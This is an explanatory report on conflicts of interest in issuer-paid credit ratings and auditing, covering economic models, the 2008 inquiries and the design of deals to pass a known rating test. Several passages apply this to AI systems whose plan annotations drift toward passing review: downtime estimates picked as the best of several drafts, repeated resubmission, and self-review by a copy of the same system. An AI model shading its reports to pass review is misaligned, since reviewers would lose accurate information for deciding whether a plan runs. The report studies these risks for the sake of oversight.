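# Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings and Auditor Independence: Evidence on Self-Interested Assessment and Its Use in Reviewing AI Plans

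## Who prepares, who checks and who pays

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and an audit firm judges whether a company's published accounts are fair. Investors rely on both judgements, but the borrower usually pays for the rating and the company pays for the audit. The borrower and the company also have a say in which firm does the work, so a firm that gives an unfavourable judgement may lose the client.

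This report calls the party whose product or statement is assessed the preparer, and the party that assesses it the checker. Bond issuers are preparers whose checkers are rating agencies, and companies are preparers whose checkers are auditors. An AI system that writes a plan and estimates its effects is also a preparer, and its checker is whoever decides whether the plan may go ahead. Economists and regulators have studied conflicts of interest in ratings and audits for decades, but how much of their evidence applies to AI plans is an open question.

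### What a credit rating states

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell. In *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, the economist Lawrence White describes the lender's difficulty as asymmetric information, meaning that the issuer usually knows more than the investor about whether the loan will be repaid. A credit rating is an agency's estimate of the risk that the issuer will not repay, relative to other borrowers. A typical scale runs from AAA at the top to D for a borrower in default, and bonds rated BBB- or above count as "investment grade".

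The *Updated Investor Bulletin* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, explains that a credit rating does not indicate whether a bond is cheap or expensive, or how easily an investor could sell it. Even an AAA rating does not guarantee repayment. Some rating agencies grade only the likelihood of default, while others also consider how much investors would lose. Agencies also look ahead over different periods, so an A from one may not mean the same as an A from another.

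Regulators, like investors, rely on ratings. In 1936, federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative, as White recounts. State insurance regulators later tied the capital an insurer must hold to the ratings of its bonds. In 1975 the SEC created an official category of recognised agencies and immediately included Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. White objects that regulators had by then given private opinions the force of law. An issuer whose bond fell below BBB- lost a class of buyers, whatever those buyers thought of the bond. The three agencies still accounted for 94.15% of outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, according to the SEC staff report (2025).

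### How the issuer came to pay

John Moody published his first bond ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors in manuals. Under this investor-pays model, the people who used the ratings paid for them. In the early 1970s the large agencies switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of the debt pays the agency. Moody's switched first and S&P followed in July 1974, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* by Jiang, Stanford and Xie.

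Nobody has settled why the agencies switched to charging issuers. One explanation White considers is that photocopiers let investors copy a friend's manual instead of subscribing. Another is that the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 alarmed the bond market and made issuers willing to pay for ratings that certified their soundness. The copying problem matters for any proposal to return to charging investors. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, find that investor-pays is efficient in their model if investors cannot use ratings they have not paid for, but that otherwise agencies produce too little information.

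Investors who pay for ratings also have an interest in the result. The SEC staff point out that an agency may know that an influential subscriber holds a bond and would gain from an upgrade, or that a subscriber is about to buy new bonds and would earn a higher yield if the rating were lower. Some investors now commission private ratings, which the agency does not publish. An insurer that needs less capital when its bonds are rated higher wants a high rating, just as an issuer would.

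Under either model, the customer can also go elsewhere. The preparer may seek several assessments and publish only the most favourable, which is called rating shopping. Catering is when the checker softens its verdict to win or keep the business. White thinks critics make too much of the payment model, since the agencies had worked under it for decades before it "blew up" in the financial crisis. That is a fair objection to the claim that the fee alone explains the failure, but it leaves open whether the fee did harm once other things had changed, such as the kind of debt the agencies were rating.

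### What an audit opinion states

An audit opinion is an accounting firm's judgement of accounts prepared by the company's own management. It is usually "unqualified", meaning the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position and results under the applicable accounting rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets US auditing standards, and its *AS 3101* also requires the auditor to state that management is responsible for the accounts. The auditor must say that it sought "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, and that it examined evidence on a test basis rather than checking every transaction. In most audits, it must also describe the matters that required the most difficult judgements.

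The PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) describes three alternatives for an auditor who cannot give an unqualified opinion. A qualified opinion means that the accounts are fair except for a named matter, an adverse opinion means that they are not fair, and a disclaimer means that the auditor gives no opinion. In practice, an audit opinion is close to a pass-or-fail verdict on a past period, whereas a credit rating is a forecast with many grades.

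The auditor addresses the report to the shareholders and the board, but the company pays for the audit. Fritz (2012), in a history of American accounting standards, recounts that the drafters of the Securities Act of 1933 debated at length whether government employees should do the audits. Colonel Arthur Carter, who ran a large accounting firm, told a Senate committee that public accountants were better equipped for the work, and the profession pointed out that independent accountants already audited almost every company on the New York Stock Exchange. Congress left the work with them. Government examiners do inspect banks, however, as Corporate Crime Reporter's *Reforms of the Auditing Profession; Improving Quality, Transparency, Governance and Accountability* (2018) notes.

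Sources disagree about how much weight to put on that decision. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, traces the demand for audits to investors, who wanted an independent party to check what management reported (*Value of the Audit*, 2021). POGO, a watchdog group, argues in *Accounting's Big Lie* that the auditor is dependent because the company chooses it, pays it and can dismiss it. Both descriptions are accurate, since investors want the audit and the company controls the contract. The tension was familiar well before 1933. Barr (1959) quotes an article reprinted in 1899 that said an auditor ought to be absolutely independent of the company, but that this was largely impossible.

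### A plan with its own annotations

Suppose that a retailer asks an AI system to move its order database to a new server. The system proposes to copy the records, stop new orders, copy whatever changed in the meantime and then switch the web shop over. It attaches three notes:

- Assumption: only the web shop writes to the order tables.
- Expected downtime: 8 minutes.
- Compute budget: 40 processor-hours.

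Plan annotations are the assumptions, expected effects and resource budgets that an AI system attaches to a plan it proposes. In plan review, a person or another AI system decides whether to let the annotated plan run.

The annotations correspond to a company's accounts, and the reviewer's decision to the audit opinion. Problems arise when the reviewer has little other information. If an accounting program also writes to the order tables every night, the move would lose some of that program's entries, and a hurried reviewer would look for that danger in the first annotation. If the reviewer relies on the annotations to approve the plan, or hands it to another copy of the system that wrote it, the preparer has in effect checked its own work.

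AI systems receive no fee for their plans, but the same problem can arise even if they have no motives. If developers train a system on completed tasks, and a plan must pass review before it can be carried out, training favours annotations that pass review. These will tend to be accurate if reviewers check carefully, but if reviewers seldom check, low estimates and confident assumptions will do as well or better. Annotations can also be wrong because of an oversight. A system that overlooked the accounting program when it wrote the steps will probably overlook it again when it writes the assumptions. Better incentives would not correct this, but a second checker with different information might.

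### Separation measures

A separation measure is a rule that changes the checker's terms of work so that the verdict depends less on the preparer. Such a rule can change any of six terms.

- Who selects the checker. Issuers and companies mostly choose their own, but a regulator, an investors' body or a lottery could do it.
- Who pays. Investors could, or a rule could limit how much one customer matters. The SEC forbids an agency to issue a rating at the request of a customer that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the last financial year, although it has granted at least one temporary exemption.
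- What else the checker may sell. Moody's took in $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and another $1.2 billion from other services, by the figures in Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. For auditors, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 severely restricted such sales to the companies they audit.
- How long the checker stays. A rule can force a change after some years. A weaker rule only discloses tenure: US auditors must state in each report the year in which they began to serve the company.
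- Who re-inspects the work. SEC staff examine every registered agency each year, but the law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The examiners can find that an agency departed from its own method, and cannot order it to adopt a better one.
- What the checker loses when it is wrong: fines, damages, its licence or its reputation. White notes that agencies like to call their ratings "opinions" because the word helps them claim a publisher's free-speech protection when investors sue.

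These measures can partly substitute for one another. Money and Banking, an economics blog, argues that a ban on side business is less urgent for agencies than for auditors, because a company has one auditor while a bond often has several ratings that investors can compare. Rules also need enforcement. SEC rules require agencies to separate the people who sell ratings from those who determine them, but in the 2024 examinations SEC staff found that a senior employee with a sales role at a small agency had discussed with an analyst the need for action on numerous ratings. The agency then called an unscheduled rating committee at short notice, apparently in response.

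### Accuracy and leniency

Judging any of these measures requires a test of the checker's verdicts that is independent of the checker. For ratings, the obvious test is default. S&P Global's *Understanding Credit Ratings* reports that 0.91% of companies rated BBB defaulted within three years, compared with 4.17% at BB, 12.41% at B and 45.67% at CCC or CC. Lower-rated companies therefore defaulted much more often. But these are an agency's own figures for companies, and the same rating can carry a different risk for other issuers. For example, corporate bonds have historically defaulted more often than municipal bonds with the same rating. The SEC also concludes that there is no agreed method for measuring the accuracy of ratings.

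A second test compares downgrades with upgrades. If an agency's first ratings err equally in both directions, the two should roughly balance over the long run. Money and Banking reports that between 1980 and 2010, Moody's downgraded structured finance securities, which are built from pools of loans, more than ten times as often as it upgraded them. The agency itself decides when to downgrade, though, so an agency that is slow to admit mistakes will look better on this test than it is.

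Researchers often judge audit quality by counting restatements, which are a company's corrections to accounts it has already published. A restatement suggests that the auditor missed something. But the count includes only errors that somebody found, and a new, stricter auditor may find old ones, so restatements can rise as auditing improves.

A backcheck avoids some of this. A second, independent assessor measures a sample of what the checker reported, and the two results are compared. US insurance regulators did something similar with private ratings. According to a press report in a consultation annex from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, the regulators' own valuation office compared its scores with the agencies' and found that smaller agencies' grades were notably higher on average. Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, dismissed the research as statistically unsound. Even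 if the comparison is sound, it shows only that the smaller agencies were more generous than the office, and data on defaults would be needed to show which of them was right.

Leniency is how favourable verdicts are on average, while accuracy is how well they match outcomes. The invented ratings below show how the two differ.

| Bond | Outcome | First ratings | Stricter ratings | Better-sorted ratings |
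|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaid | AAA | AA | AAA |
| 2 | Defaulted | AAA | AA | A |
| 3 | Repaid | AA | A | AA |
| 4 | Repaid | AA | A | AA |
| 5 | Defaulted | A | BBB | A |
| 6 | Repaid | A | BBB | AAA |

Comparing each of the four repaid bonds with each of the two that defaulted gives eight pairs. In the first ratings, the repaid bond has the higher grade in three pairs, the lower grade in three, and the same grade in two, which is no better than chance. The stricter ratings are one grade lower for every bond, so all eight comparisons stay the same. The better-sorted ratings have the same number of AAA, AA and A grades as the first set, so they are exactly as lenient, but they give the repaid bond the higher grade in all eight pairs.

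An investor who buys only bonds rated AA or above would buy four under the first ratings and two under the stricter ones, and in each case one would default. Stricter ratings can still help if each grade is supposed to stand for a fixed risk of default and an agency has inflated all its grades equally, because lowering them all brings them closer to the truth. But an investor who knew about the inflation could make that correction alone. Lowering every grade equally would not turn the second column of grades into the third.

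The same confusion can arise in plan review, because a reviewer who rejects twice as many plans will stop more bad ones even when picking at random. An advantage over ratings is that when a plan is run, the retailer can time the downtime, read the processor-hours from a log and find out within a day how good the annotations were. Rejected plans are harder to judge because nobody runs them, unless the reviewer tries some on a copy of the database to see which would have worked.

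### What each kind of evidence can establish

Economists use models to work out what a self-interested checker would do, given assumptions about fees, reputation and what investors can see. Such a model can show that a mechanism is logically consistent and which condition it depends on, but not how large the effect is in a real market.

Official inquiries can obtain internal emails and sworn testimony, so they can trace how pressure reached a particular analyst or auditor. But they are set up in response to disasters, and without the same records from deals that went well, it is hard to tell whether the pressure caused the failure or was always there.

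Statistical studies cover thousands of ratings or audits and can estimate how large an effect is. But preparers who pay more, or who buy consulting from their auditor, also differ from the rest in other ways, so the effect of payment is hard to isolate. The most convincing studies compare two checkers when the payment rule changed for only one of them.

Experiments deal with that by assigning the payment rule at random. Laboratory experiments make the cause clear, but participants usually play for small sums and have no career at stake. Field experiments randomly assign the rule to working professionals and provide about the best evidence available on this subject, but they are rare, and each covers one industry in one place.

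Tests of AI models are the easiest to repeat. A researcher can show a model the same plan thousands of times, with and without saying that the model wrote it, and count how often the verdict changes. The results cover only the models tested, which their developers may replace within months, and tasks whose right answer the researcher already knew.

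## What economic models of paid assessment predict

White objected to blaming the payment model because agencies had charged issuers for decades before anything went badly wrong. Economic models help answer this objection by showing what else must be true for payment to distort a verdict. In some of these models, the checker is honest throughout. The worked examples use invented numbers.

### Shopping among honest raters

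Suppose each agency's rating equals the bond's true quality plus a random error that averages zero, so no agency is biased. The issuer asks two agencies for ratings and publishes only the higher one. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the published rating will be too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the typical size of an error).

The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of the two errors is zero in expectation, and the gap between two independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2/√π on average, or about 1.13. The expected bias from picking the higher rating is therefore half of that, or about 0.56. It rises to 0.85 for the best of three ratings and 1.16 for the best of five. Each extra rating adds less bias than the one before, but the bias keeps growing.

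Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) use this mechanism to explain why inflated ratings appeared when they did. For most of the time that issuers had been paying for ratings, upgrades outnumbered downgrades. Skreta and Veldkamp propose that increasing asset complexity triggered the inflation. For a plain corporate bond, agencies might typically err by a tenth of a grade, so publishing the best of three ratings gains the issuer only 0.08 of a grade, which gives it little reason to shop. For a security built from thousands of loans with a short history, the typical error might be a whole grade, and publishing the best of three gains 0.85 of a grade. Complexity therefore makes each instance of shopping more harmful and gives more issuers a reason to do it, even if agencies remain equally honest.

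One important assumption is that the agencies' errors are independent. Agencies that use the same data and similar methods will tend to agree, so an issuer gains less by shopping for the best rating. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the bias from shopping is half what it would be with independent errors. But the agencies will then share errors that publishing every rating would not reveal.

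The other assumption is that investors do not correct for shopping. An investor who knew that an issuer had asked exactly two agencies could subtract 0.56 from the published rating. The corrected rating would have a typical error of 0.83, compared with 1 for a single rating and 0.71 for the average of both. In practice, investors rarely know how many agencies an issuer asked, so they usually cannot tell an issuer that asked one from an issuer that asked five, whose rating is 1.16 too high on average. Shopping therefore makes ratings less accurate as well as more lenient, because bonds from issuers that ask more agencies rank higher than they should.

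An AI system can shop for a favorable estimate without intending to mislead. If it drafts five independent estimates of a plan's downtime, each with a typical error of 2 minutes, and attaches the lowest, it will understate the downtime by 2.3 minutes on average. Resubmitting a plan has a similar effect. If a reviewer wrongly passes one bad plan in ten and each review is independent, a bad plan that can be submitted up to five times will pass 41% of the time.

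### The fee against the reputation

Catering requires a checker that is willing to misreport. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models when misreporting is profitable. In the model, a bond is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad bonds can default. The agency posts its fee, investigates the bond privately and shows the issuer a proposed rating, which the issuer then decides whether to buy. This follows actual practice fairly closely, since an agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating.

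An issuer has no reason to buy a bad rating, so the agency earns nothing by proposing one. If its investigation points to a bad bond and it proposes a good rating anyway, it collects the fee but takes a risk. Investors will find out if the bond really is bad and then defaults, and from then on they will ignore the agency's ratings. The agency therefore inflates when

F > a × d × L

where F is the fee, a is the chance that the agency's investigation gave the right answer, d is the chance that a bad bond defaults, and L is the present value of the profits the agency would lose if investors caught it.

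In every row except the last, the hypothetical agency's investigations are right 80% of the time and it has $5 million of future profits to lose.

| Case | Fee | Chance that a bad bond defaults | Expected loss from inflating | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | $0.6m | 25% | $1.0m | Honesty |
| Boom | $0.6m | 10% | $0.4m | Inflation |
| Large client | $1.2m | 25% | $1.0m | Inflation |
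| Future profits fall to $2.5m | $0.6m | 25% | $0.5m | Inflation |

A boom also raises the left side of the inequality. The most an agency can charge is what a good rating is worth to the issuer, which in the model depends on the share of "trusting" investors, who take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these may be pension fund managers, who have little reason to check ratings because their pay hardly depends on how the investments turn out. If more investors stop checking for themselves during a boom, a good rating helps the issuer sell more bonds, and the agency can charge more.

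More accurate investigations have an ambiguous effect on the incentive to inflate ratings. A bond that the agency privately judged bad is more likely to default, so inflating its rating is riskier. But a good rating is also more valuable to trusting investors, which raises the fee.

The model probably overstates how well reputation works, because it assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied. Bolton and colleagues call this assumption "somewhat extreme". After the crash, the president of S&P told Congress that the agency's data and assumptions had significantly underestimated the severity of what happened. An agency that had lied would say the same thing as one that had made an honest mistake. If investors recognise only half of the lies, the right side of the inequality halves.

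The value of a reputation also depends on future profits. In a two-period version of the model, the agency always inflates ratings in the second period because it has no later profits to protect. It is honest in the first period only if it values second-period profits at more than 1/(a × d) times first-period profits. With the ordinary-times figures above, a × d is 0.2, so second-period profits must be worth more than five times first-period profits. Bolton and colleagues expect this condition to fail towards the end of a boom, when the agency sees less business ahead.

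Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, derive the value of reputation inside their model and reach a more pessimistic result. Reputation disciplines an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax. It can build a reputation by rating accurately, and once that reputation is good enough, it is certain to exploit it by inflating ratings.

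Whether an agency profits from inflating its ratings of complex products depends partly on how much of its income comes from them. For a rough calculation, suppose inflating earns the agency an extra amount equal to one year's income from complex products, but carries a 5% chance of exposure, which would lose it ten years' total income. The expected loss is half a year's total income. The gain is smaller than this if complex products bring in a tenth of total income, but larger if they bring in two-thirds.

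### Adjusting the product to the grade

An issuer that cannot change a bad rating can still restructure the bond to get a good rating for part of it. Bankers can pool debts and sell claims on the pool in slices called tranches, with losses falling on the junior tranches first. In an extension of the model by Bolton and colleagues, the agency is honest and perfectly informed. When the agency proposes a bad rating, the issuer splits the bond so that the senior tranche is just safe enough to earn a good one. The issuer keeps the junior tranche at a loss and sells the senior tranche to trusting investors.

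Although the rating is correct, Bolton and colleagues find that the exercise destroys value because trusting investors overpay and buy too much. This conclusion depends heavily on treating all investors as trusting, which rules out any legitimate demand for safer slices. The narrower claim that a known pass mark gives the preparer a reason to aim just above it seems sound.

### Removing the link between fee and verdict

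In 2008 the three large agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay for the initial analysis of structured products in advance. In the model, a fee that does not depend on the rating ends catering but not shopping, because the issuer can still withhold a bad rating. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require agencies to publish every rating an issuer has paid for.

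But if accuracy takes effort that the issuer cannot observe, an agency paid in advance will do as little work as possible. In the extreme, its ratings are no better than chance, and issuers, expecting this, do not hire it. Bolton and colleagues therefore also want someone to oversee the agencies' methods, but US law bars the SEC from regulating those methods. They also concede that an issuer with more bonds to sell can still reward a generous agency by hiring it again.

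Mathis and colleagues favour a "platform-pays" model, in which the issuer deals with a central body that arranges the rating. This should also reduce the agency's incentive to please the issuer for the sake of repeat business, provided that the issuer cannot influence which agency the platform chooses.

### The auditor's stake in keeping a client

Linda DeAngelo described an additional reason for auditors to fear losing a client in 1981. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out her argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. She assumes that a company is cheaper to audit once the auditor knows it. If the first year costs $150,000 and the second $100,000, a newcomer in the second year would still face a cost of $150,000, so the incumbent can charge up to that amount and make $50,000. Competing firms anticipate this profit and bid the first year's fee down to $100,000, which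 is below cost.

Over two years the winning auditor breaks even, but if the client leaves after the first year, the auditor has lost $50,000. Economists call the later surplus a quasi-rent. The auditor needs it to recover an earlier investment, even though it looks like excess profit. Because the client can threaten to take this surplus away, management has bargaining power over the auditor.

DeAngelo then argues that the auditor's other clients offset this power. If they discover that the auditor went easy on one client, some may leave and take their quasi-rents with them. She describes these quasi-rents as a collateral bond, a deposit that the auditor forfeits if it cheats. Suppose every client is worth $50,000, leniency has a 10% chance of coming to light, and a fifth of the other clients would then leave. An auditor with 10 clients would gain $50,000 by giving in, against an expected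 loss of $9,000. For an auditor with 200 clients, the expected loss is $199,000. With these figures, the expected loss exceeds the gain once an auditor has more than 51 clients.

Simunic and Stein object that the whole argument assumes auditing has a significant learning curve, which nobody had shown. They also find the link between a large bond and good detection vague. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. A firm with much to lose has a clear incentive to report what it finds, but it is less obvious why it would find more.

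Who makes the decision inside the firm also matters. Large audit firms work through local offices, which sign up clients and issue the reports. In *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000), the largest client of each of the five biggest US firms accounted for less than 0.2% of the total sales of the firm's audited clients, while the average client accounted for about 8% of the total for its local office. Some offices had only one listed client. If partners' pay depends on their own clients, an office may give in to a company whose loss would barely affect the firm as a whole. Other offices would bear part of the damage to the firm's reputation.

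### Why charging investors is no simple cure

Charging the people who rely on the verdict, rather than the preparer, would remove the issuer's fee from the inequality, but it would bring back the copying problem, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose that rating a bond properly costs $60,000 and that the rating is worth $10,000 to each of 20 investors. Its total value to them is $200,000, well above the cost. But if three subscribe and the other 17 learn the rating from them, or guess it by watching what they buy, the agency can collect at most $30,000. It will either not rate the bond or do a cheaper job. Keeping the rating secret protects the agency's income, but then investors who don't subscribe go without it, and several agencies or investors may pay for the same analysis.

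Investors also do not always want an accurate rating. An insurer that holds $100 million of bonds might have to set aside capital equal to 5% of their value if the bonds have a low rating, but only 1% if they have a high one. The high rating would free $4 million. If capital costs the insurer 8% a year, that is worth $320,000 annually, whether or not the bonds are any safer.

Some evidence suggests that such rules give ratings a value of their own. Bolton and colleagues cite Kisgen and Strahan's study of Dominion, a rating agency that the SEC recognised in 2003. Recognition changed how Dominion's ratings affected bond yields only where regulations made official status important.

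In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley attribute problems with ratings more to regulators' reliance on them and to risk-based capital requirements than to who pays. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound, though some distortion remains because whoever buys a rating need not reveal it. If they are right, charging investors instead of issuers would leave the main cause in place.

### When re-inspection deters

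So far the only thing that can expose a bad verdict is a default or a scandal. A regulator could instead re-inspect a random sample of the checker's work. Shading a verdict then stops paying when

q × L > G

where q is the chance that a re-inspection catches a shaded verdict, L is what the checker then loses, and G is what it gains by shading. If shading one report earns $500 and discovery costs $12,000, the chance of being caught must exceed 4.2%. Where the second inspection misses half of the shaded reports, the regulator has to inspect twice as many.

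This is the same comparison as the one between fee and reputation, except that a random check replaces the default. Random checks are useful because a regulator can keep the inspection rate steady in a boom, when defaults become rare and the temptation is strongest. They can also catch a biased verdict before anyone has lost money. They require a reasonably reliable second measurement, which is easier to get for something like factory pollution, as in a later field experiment in Gujarat, than for the ten-year risk of a bond.

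The condition is not enough to deter repeated cheating when the loss does not grow with the number of offences. In the example, at a 5% chance of detection, shading one report gains $500 but has an expected cost of $600, so it is unprofitable. But if the penalty is dismissal, the checker loses $12,000 however many reports it shaded. Shading 20 reports gains $10,000. The chance that inspectors catch at least one is 64%, so the expected loss is only about $7,700 and the cheating is profitable. A penalty for each shaded report would fix this, if the checker can afford to pay it. Otherwise inspectors must check more often.

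### Where the models disagree

Shopping and catering both lead to ratings that are too high, but they respond differently when something changes.

| Change | Honest raters, shopping issuer | Rater weighing fee against reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Another agency enters | More bias | Unclear: lower fees, but less future profit to lose |
| Bad bonds default less often | No direct effect | More inflation |
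| The issuer pays before the verdict | No effect while it can withhold ratings | Less inflation, and perhaps less careful work |
| Agencies must publish every rating | Bias disappears | Inflation continues if generosity still wins business |

The effect of competition is the most contested prediction. Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies serve the market worse than one honest agency, because the issuer can publish the good rating when the two disagree. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings. In an earlier model by the same three economists, banks advise customers on their own products, and competition reduces overselling because each bank needs to set its products apart. Rating agencies face less of that pressure because an issuer can buy two ratings for the same bond.

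The models also differ on whether reputation is enough to keep rating agencies honest. Cole and Cooley think it generally is, whereas Mathis and colleagues find that it fails once an agency earns enough from rating complex products. Their dispute is partly about what happened to the agencies' income before 2008, which researchers can measure.

It is harder to predict when during a boom ratings will become less honest. Defaults are rare throughout a boom, which tempts an agency to be less honest, but at the start the agency also expects years of good profits, which give it a reason to stay honest. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, the value of reputation changes with fees, default rates, expectations and the competition for analysts, so ratings quality depends on how these change together.

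The fee inequality points towards leniency with large clients if the loss from exposure stays the same, but for auditors that loss often grows with the client's size. Reynolds and Francis calculate that a lawsuit claiming 10% of the value of a company the size of General Motors would have been for more than the annual worldwide revenue of any of the big audit firms. They found that audit offices were, if anything, stricter with their larger clients. Francis held a professorship named after the audit firm KPMG, and sent the paper to the SEC while it was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. An auditor's fear of being sued can outweigh its fear of losing the fee, but a rating agency that can defend its ratings in court as opinions has less reason to fear lawsuits.

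## Official inquiries into structured-finance ratings before 2008

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home mortgages and gave 90% of them by value its highest grade. Most of those top ratings were later downgraded. Three official inquiries had the power to question the agencies about this. SEC staff examined the agencies first and published *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations of Select Credit Rating Agencies* (2008). Congress then set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, whose staff wrote *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010) for a public hearing. The commissioners had not approved this preliminary report. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed and reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents for *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

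### From a pool of mortgages to tranches

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank transfers a pool of mortgages to a separate legal entity, which sells bonds and pays them out of the borrowers' monthly payments. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) works the same way, except that its pool can hold other kinds of debt, including tranches of mortgage-backed securities. The Commission's staff give these simplified proportions for a typical mortgage-backed security and for a CDO built from BBB tranches:

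| Tranche | Mortgage-backed security | CDO |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 80% | 76% |
| AA and A | 15% | 14% |
| BBB | 3% | 6% |
| Lowest tranches | 2% | 4% |

Every bond in the CDO's pool is rated BBB, yet three-quarters of the securities issued against the pool are rated AAA. This can be legitimate if the bonds do not all default together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff illustrate this with two bonds that each have a 50% chance of default, and a senior tranche that loses money only if both default. The senior tranche has a 25% chance of loss if the defaults are independent, but a 50% chance if the bonds always default together, in which case tranching does not reduce its holder's risk of loss.

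Securities from the second round of slicing are much more fragile than those from the first. Suppose every mortgage pool loses 4% of its value. With the proportions above, the AAA tranches of the mortgage-backed securities lose nothing, because the tranches below them absorb losses up to 20% of the pool. The BBB tranches absorb losses between 2% and 5% of the pool, so they lose two-thirds of their value. A CDO made of those BBB tranches also loses two-thirds of its value, which wipes out its lower tranches and 56% of its AAA tranche.

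### How the underwriter obtained the rating

Gary Witt, a managing director in Moody's CDO group in 2004 and 2005, described to the Commission how Moody's rated CDOs in *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010). The underwriter, the investment bank that designed the deal and sold the bonds, approached Moody's with a description of the CDO a month or two before the planned sale. Moody's assigned one analyst to the numbers and another to the legal documents. They exchanged information with the bankers through calls, visits and emails, and calculated about a hundred expected losses for each deal under different assumptions about interest rates and the timing of defaults. A committee then decided the ratings, based largely on these results.

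Moody's benchmark for a AAA bond (which it writes Aaa) was an expected loss of less than 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. For the top of the BBB range, the benchmark was 0.605%, or $6,050.

An underwriter that missed the target could change the deal. If it proposed $410 million of AAA bonds on a $500 million pool, and the agency's model required a 20% cushion below them, it could cut the AAA tranche to $400 million, replace some of the loans, or dispute the analysts' assumptions. If the analysts would not change their assumptions, it could take the deal to another agency and owe the first at most a small fee. According to Witt, underwriters could switch at any time and used that threat to get their way on whatever concerned them. Switching cost them little because most investors hardly distinguished between the better-known agencies.

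Revising a draft is not corrupt, and a thicker cushion does make the senior tranche safer, but Witt still thought the concern about closeness was legitimate. The offering documents typically made the sale conditional on each tranche getting a particular rating, so the underwriter had to know the ratings before selling anything. He suggested that the SEC could ban this wording and make agencies wait, perhaps four weeks, before issuing a rating. Investors would then have to buy without knowing the rating, and underwriters would find it harder to shop for ratings.

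### Designing to a known test

The bankers who structured these deals had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could score a draft before any analyst saw it. Moody's also published its CDO method on its website. For CDOs whose managers were still buying assets, Moody's modelled a pool of identical bonds with the average rating, recovery rate and life that the manager had promised to maintain. The manager later ran Moody's model on the actual bonds to check the assumed correlation between their defaults.

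An invented example shows how a preparer can exploit a known test. A pool holds two California bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and the senior tranche loses money only if both default. The agency rates the tranche AAA if its test puts the chance of a loss at 1% or less. The test assumes that bonds from the same state default together, so the calculated chance is 10% and the tranche does not get AAA.

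The underwriter swaps one California bond for a Florida bond that also has a 10% chance of default. The test treats bonds from different states as independent, so it multiplies 10% by 10% to get 1%, and the senior tranche is now rated AAA. But if both bonds would default only when house prices fell nationwide, they would still default together, and the real risk to the tranche would still be 10%.

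In this example, the underwriter described both bonds correctly and the agency applied its rule honestly. With the software, an underwriter could try hundreds of such swaps and keep the ones that raised the score for the least money. If two bonds score the same, the underwriter gains by choosing the cheaper one, which may be cheaper because investors think it is riskier than its score indicates. A test that was fairly accurate for ordinary pools can therefore greatly overrate pools that an underwriter has built to score well on it.

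The contents of actual CDOs fit this account. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, examined 534 CDOs covered by two bond insurers. On average, 70% of the assets were residential mortgage or home-equity securities, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs backed by housing. About three-quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. But underwriters may have used these assets because they were plentiful, so the concentration does not prove that they were looking for weaknesses in the models.

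Witt accepted that issuers who know a rating method will structure deals to fit it, but he still preferred that agencies publish their methods. Publishing a method protects against catering, because outsiders can catch an agency that departs from it to favour an issuer. But it also lets every underwriter find and exploit any error in the method.

### What the investigators found inside the agencies

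The three large agencies' combined revenue rose from $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007. Managers watched their share of this business closely. In a 2003 email that the Senate subcommittee obtained, Brian Clarkson, a senior executive who later became president of Moody's, praised a team for winning 96% of its market against a target of 95%. The email did not appear to mention whether the ratings had been accurate. Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director, told the investigators there was an unspoken understanding that managers who lost market share would lose their jobs. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, someone emailed its CDO managers to ask whether a fall in market share from over 98% to 94% was a reason for concern.

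Some of the pressure fell on individual analysts. Richard Michalek, a lawyer who reviewed deal documents at Moody's, testified that Clarkson had asked him to explain why he should not be fired, after bankers complained that he made too many comments. According to Witt, someone at Goldman Sachs asked him in late 2004 or early 2005 to keep Michalek off the bank's CDOs for a year, and said that refusing would lead to a call to one of Witt's superiors. Witt thought Michalek exceptionally thorough and feared for his job. The two men discussed the request and agreed to comply. The bank had in effect vetoed a particular reviewer of its own deals, apparently because his careful reviews raised its legal bills.

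At S&P, the pressure reached the rating criteria. Managers planned a meeting in 2004 to discuss adjusting the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". In 2005 a research director wrote that S&P could have released a new version of its mortgage model months earlier if staff had not had to adjust the subprime results to preserve market share. (Subprime loans are loans to borrowers with weak credit.)

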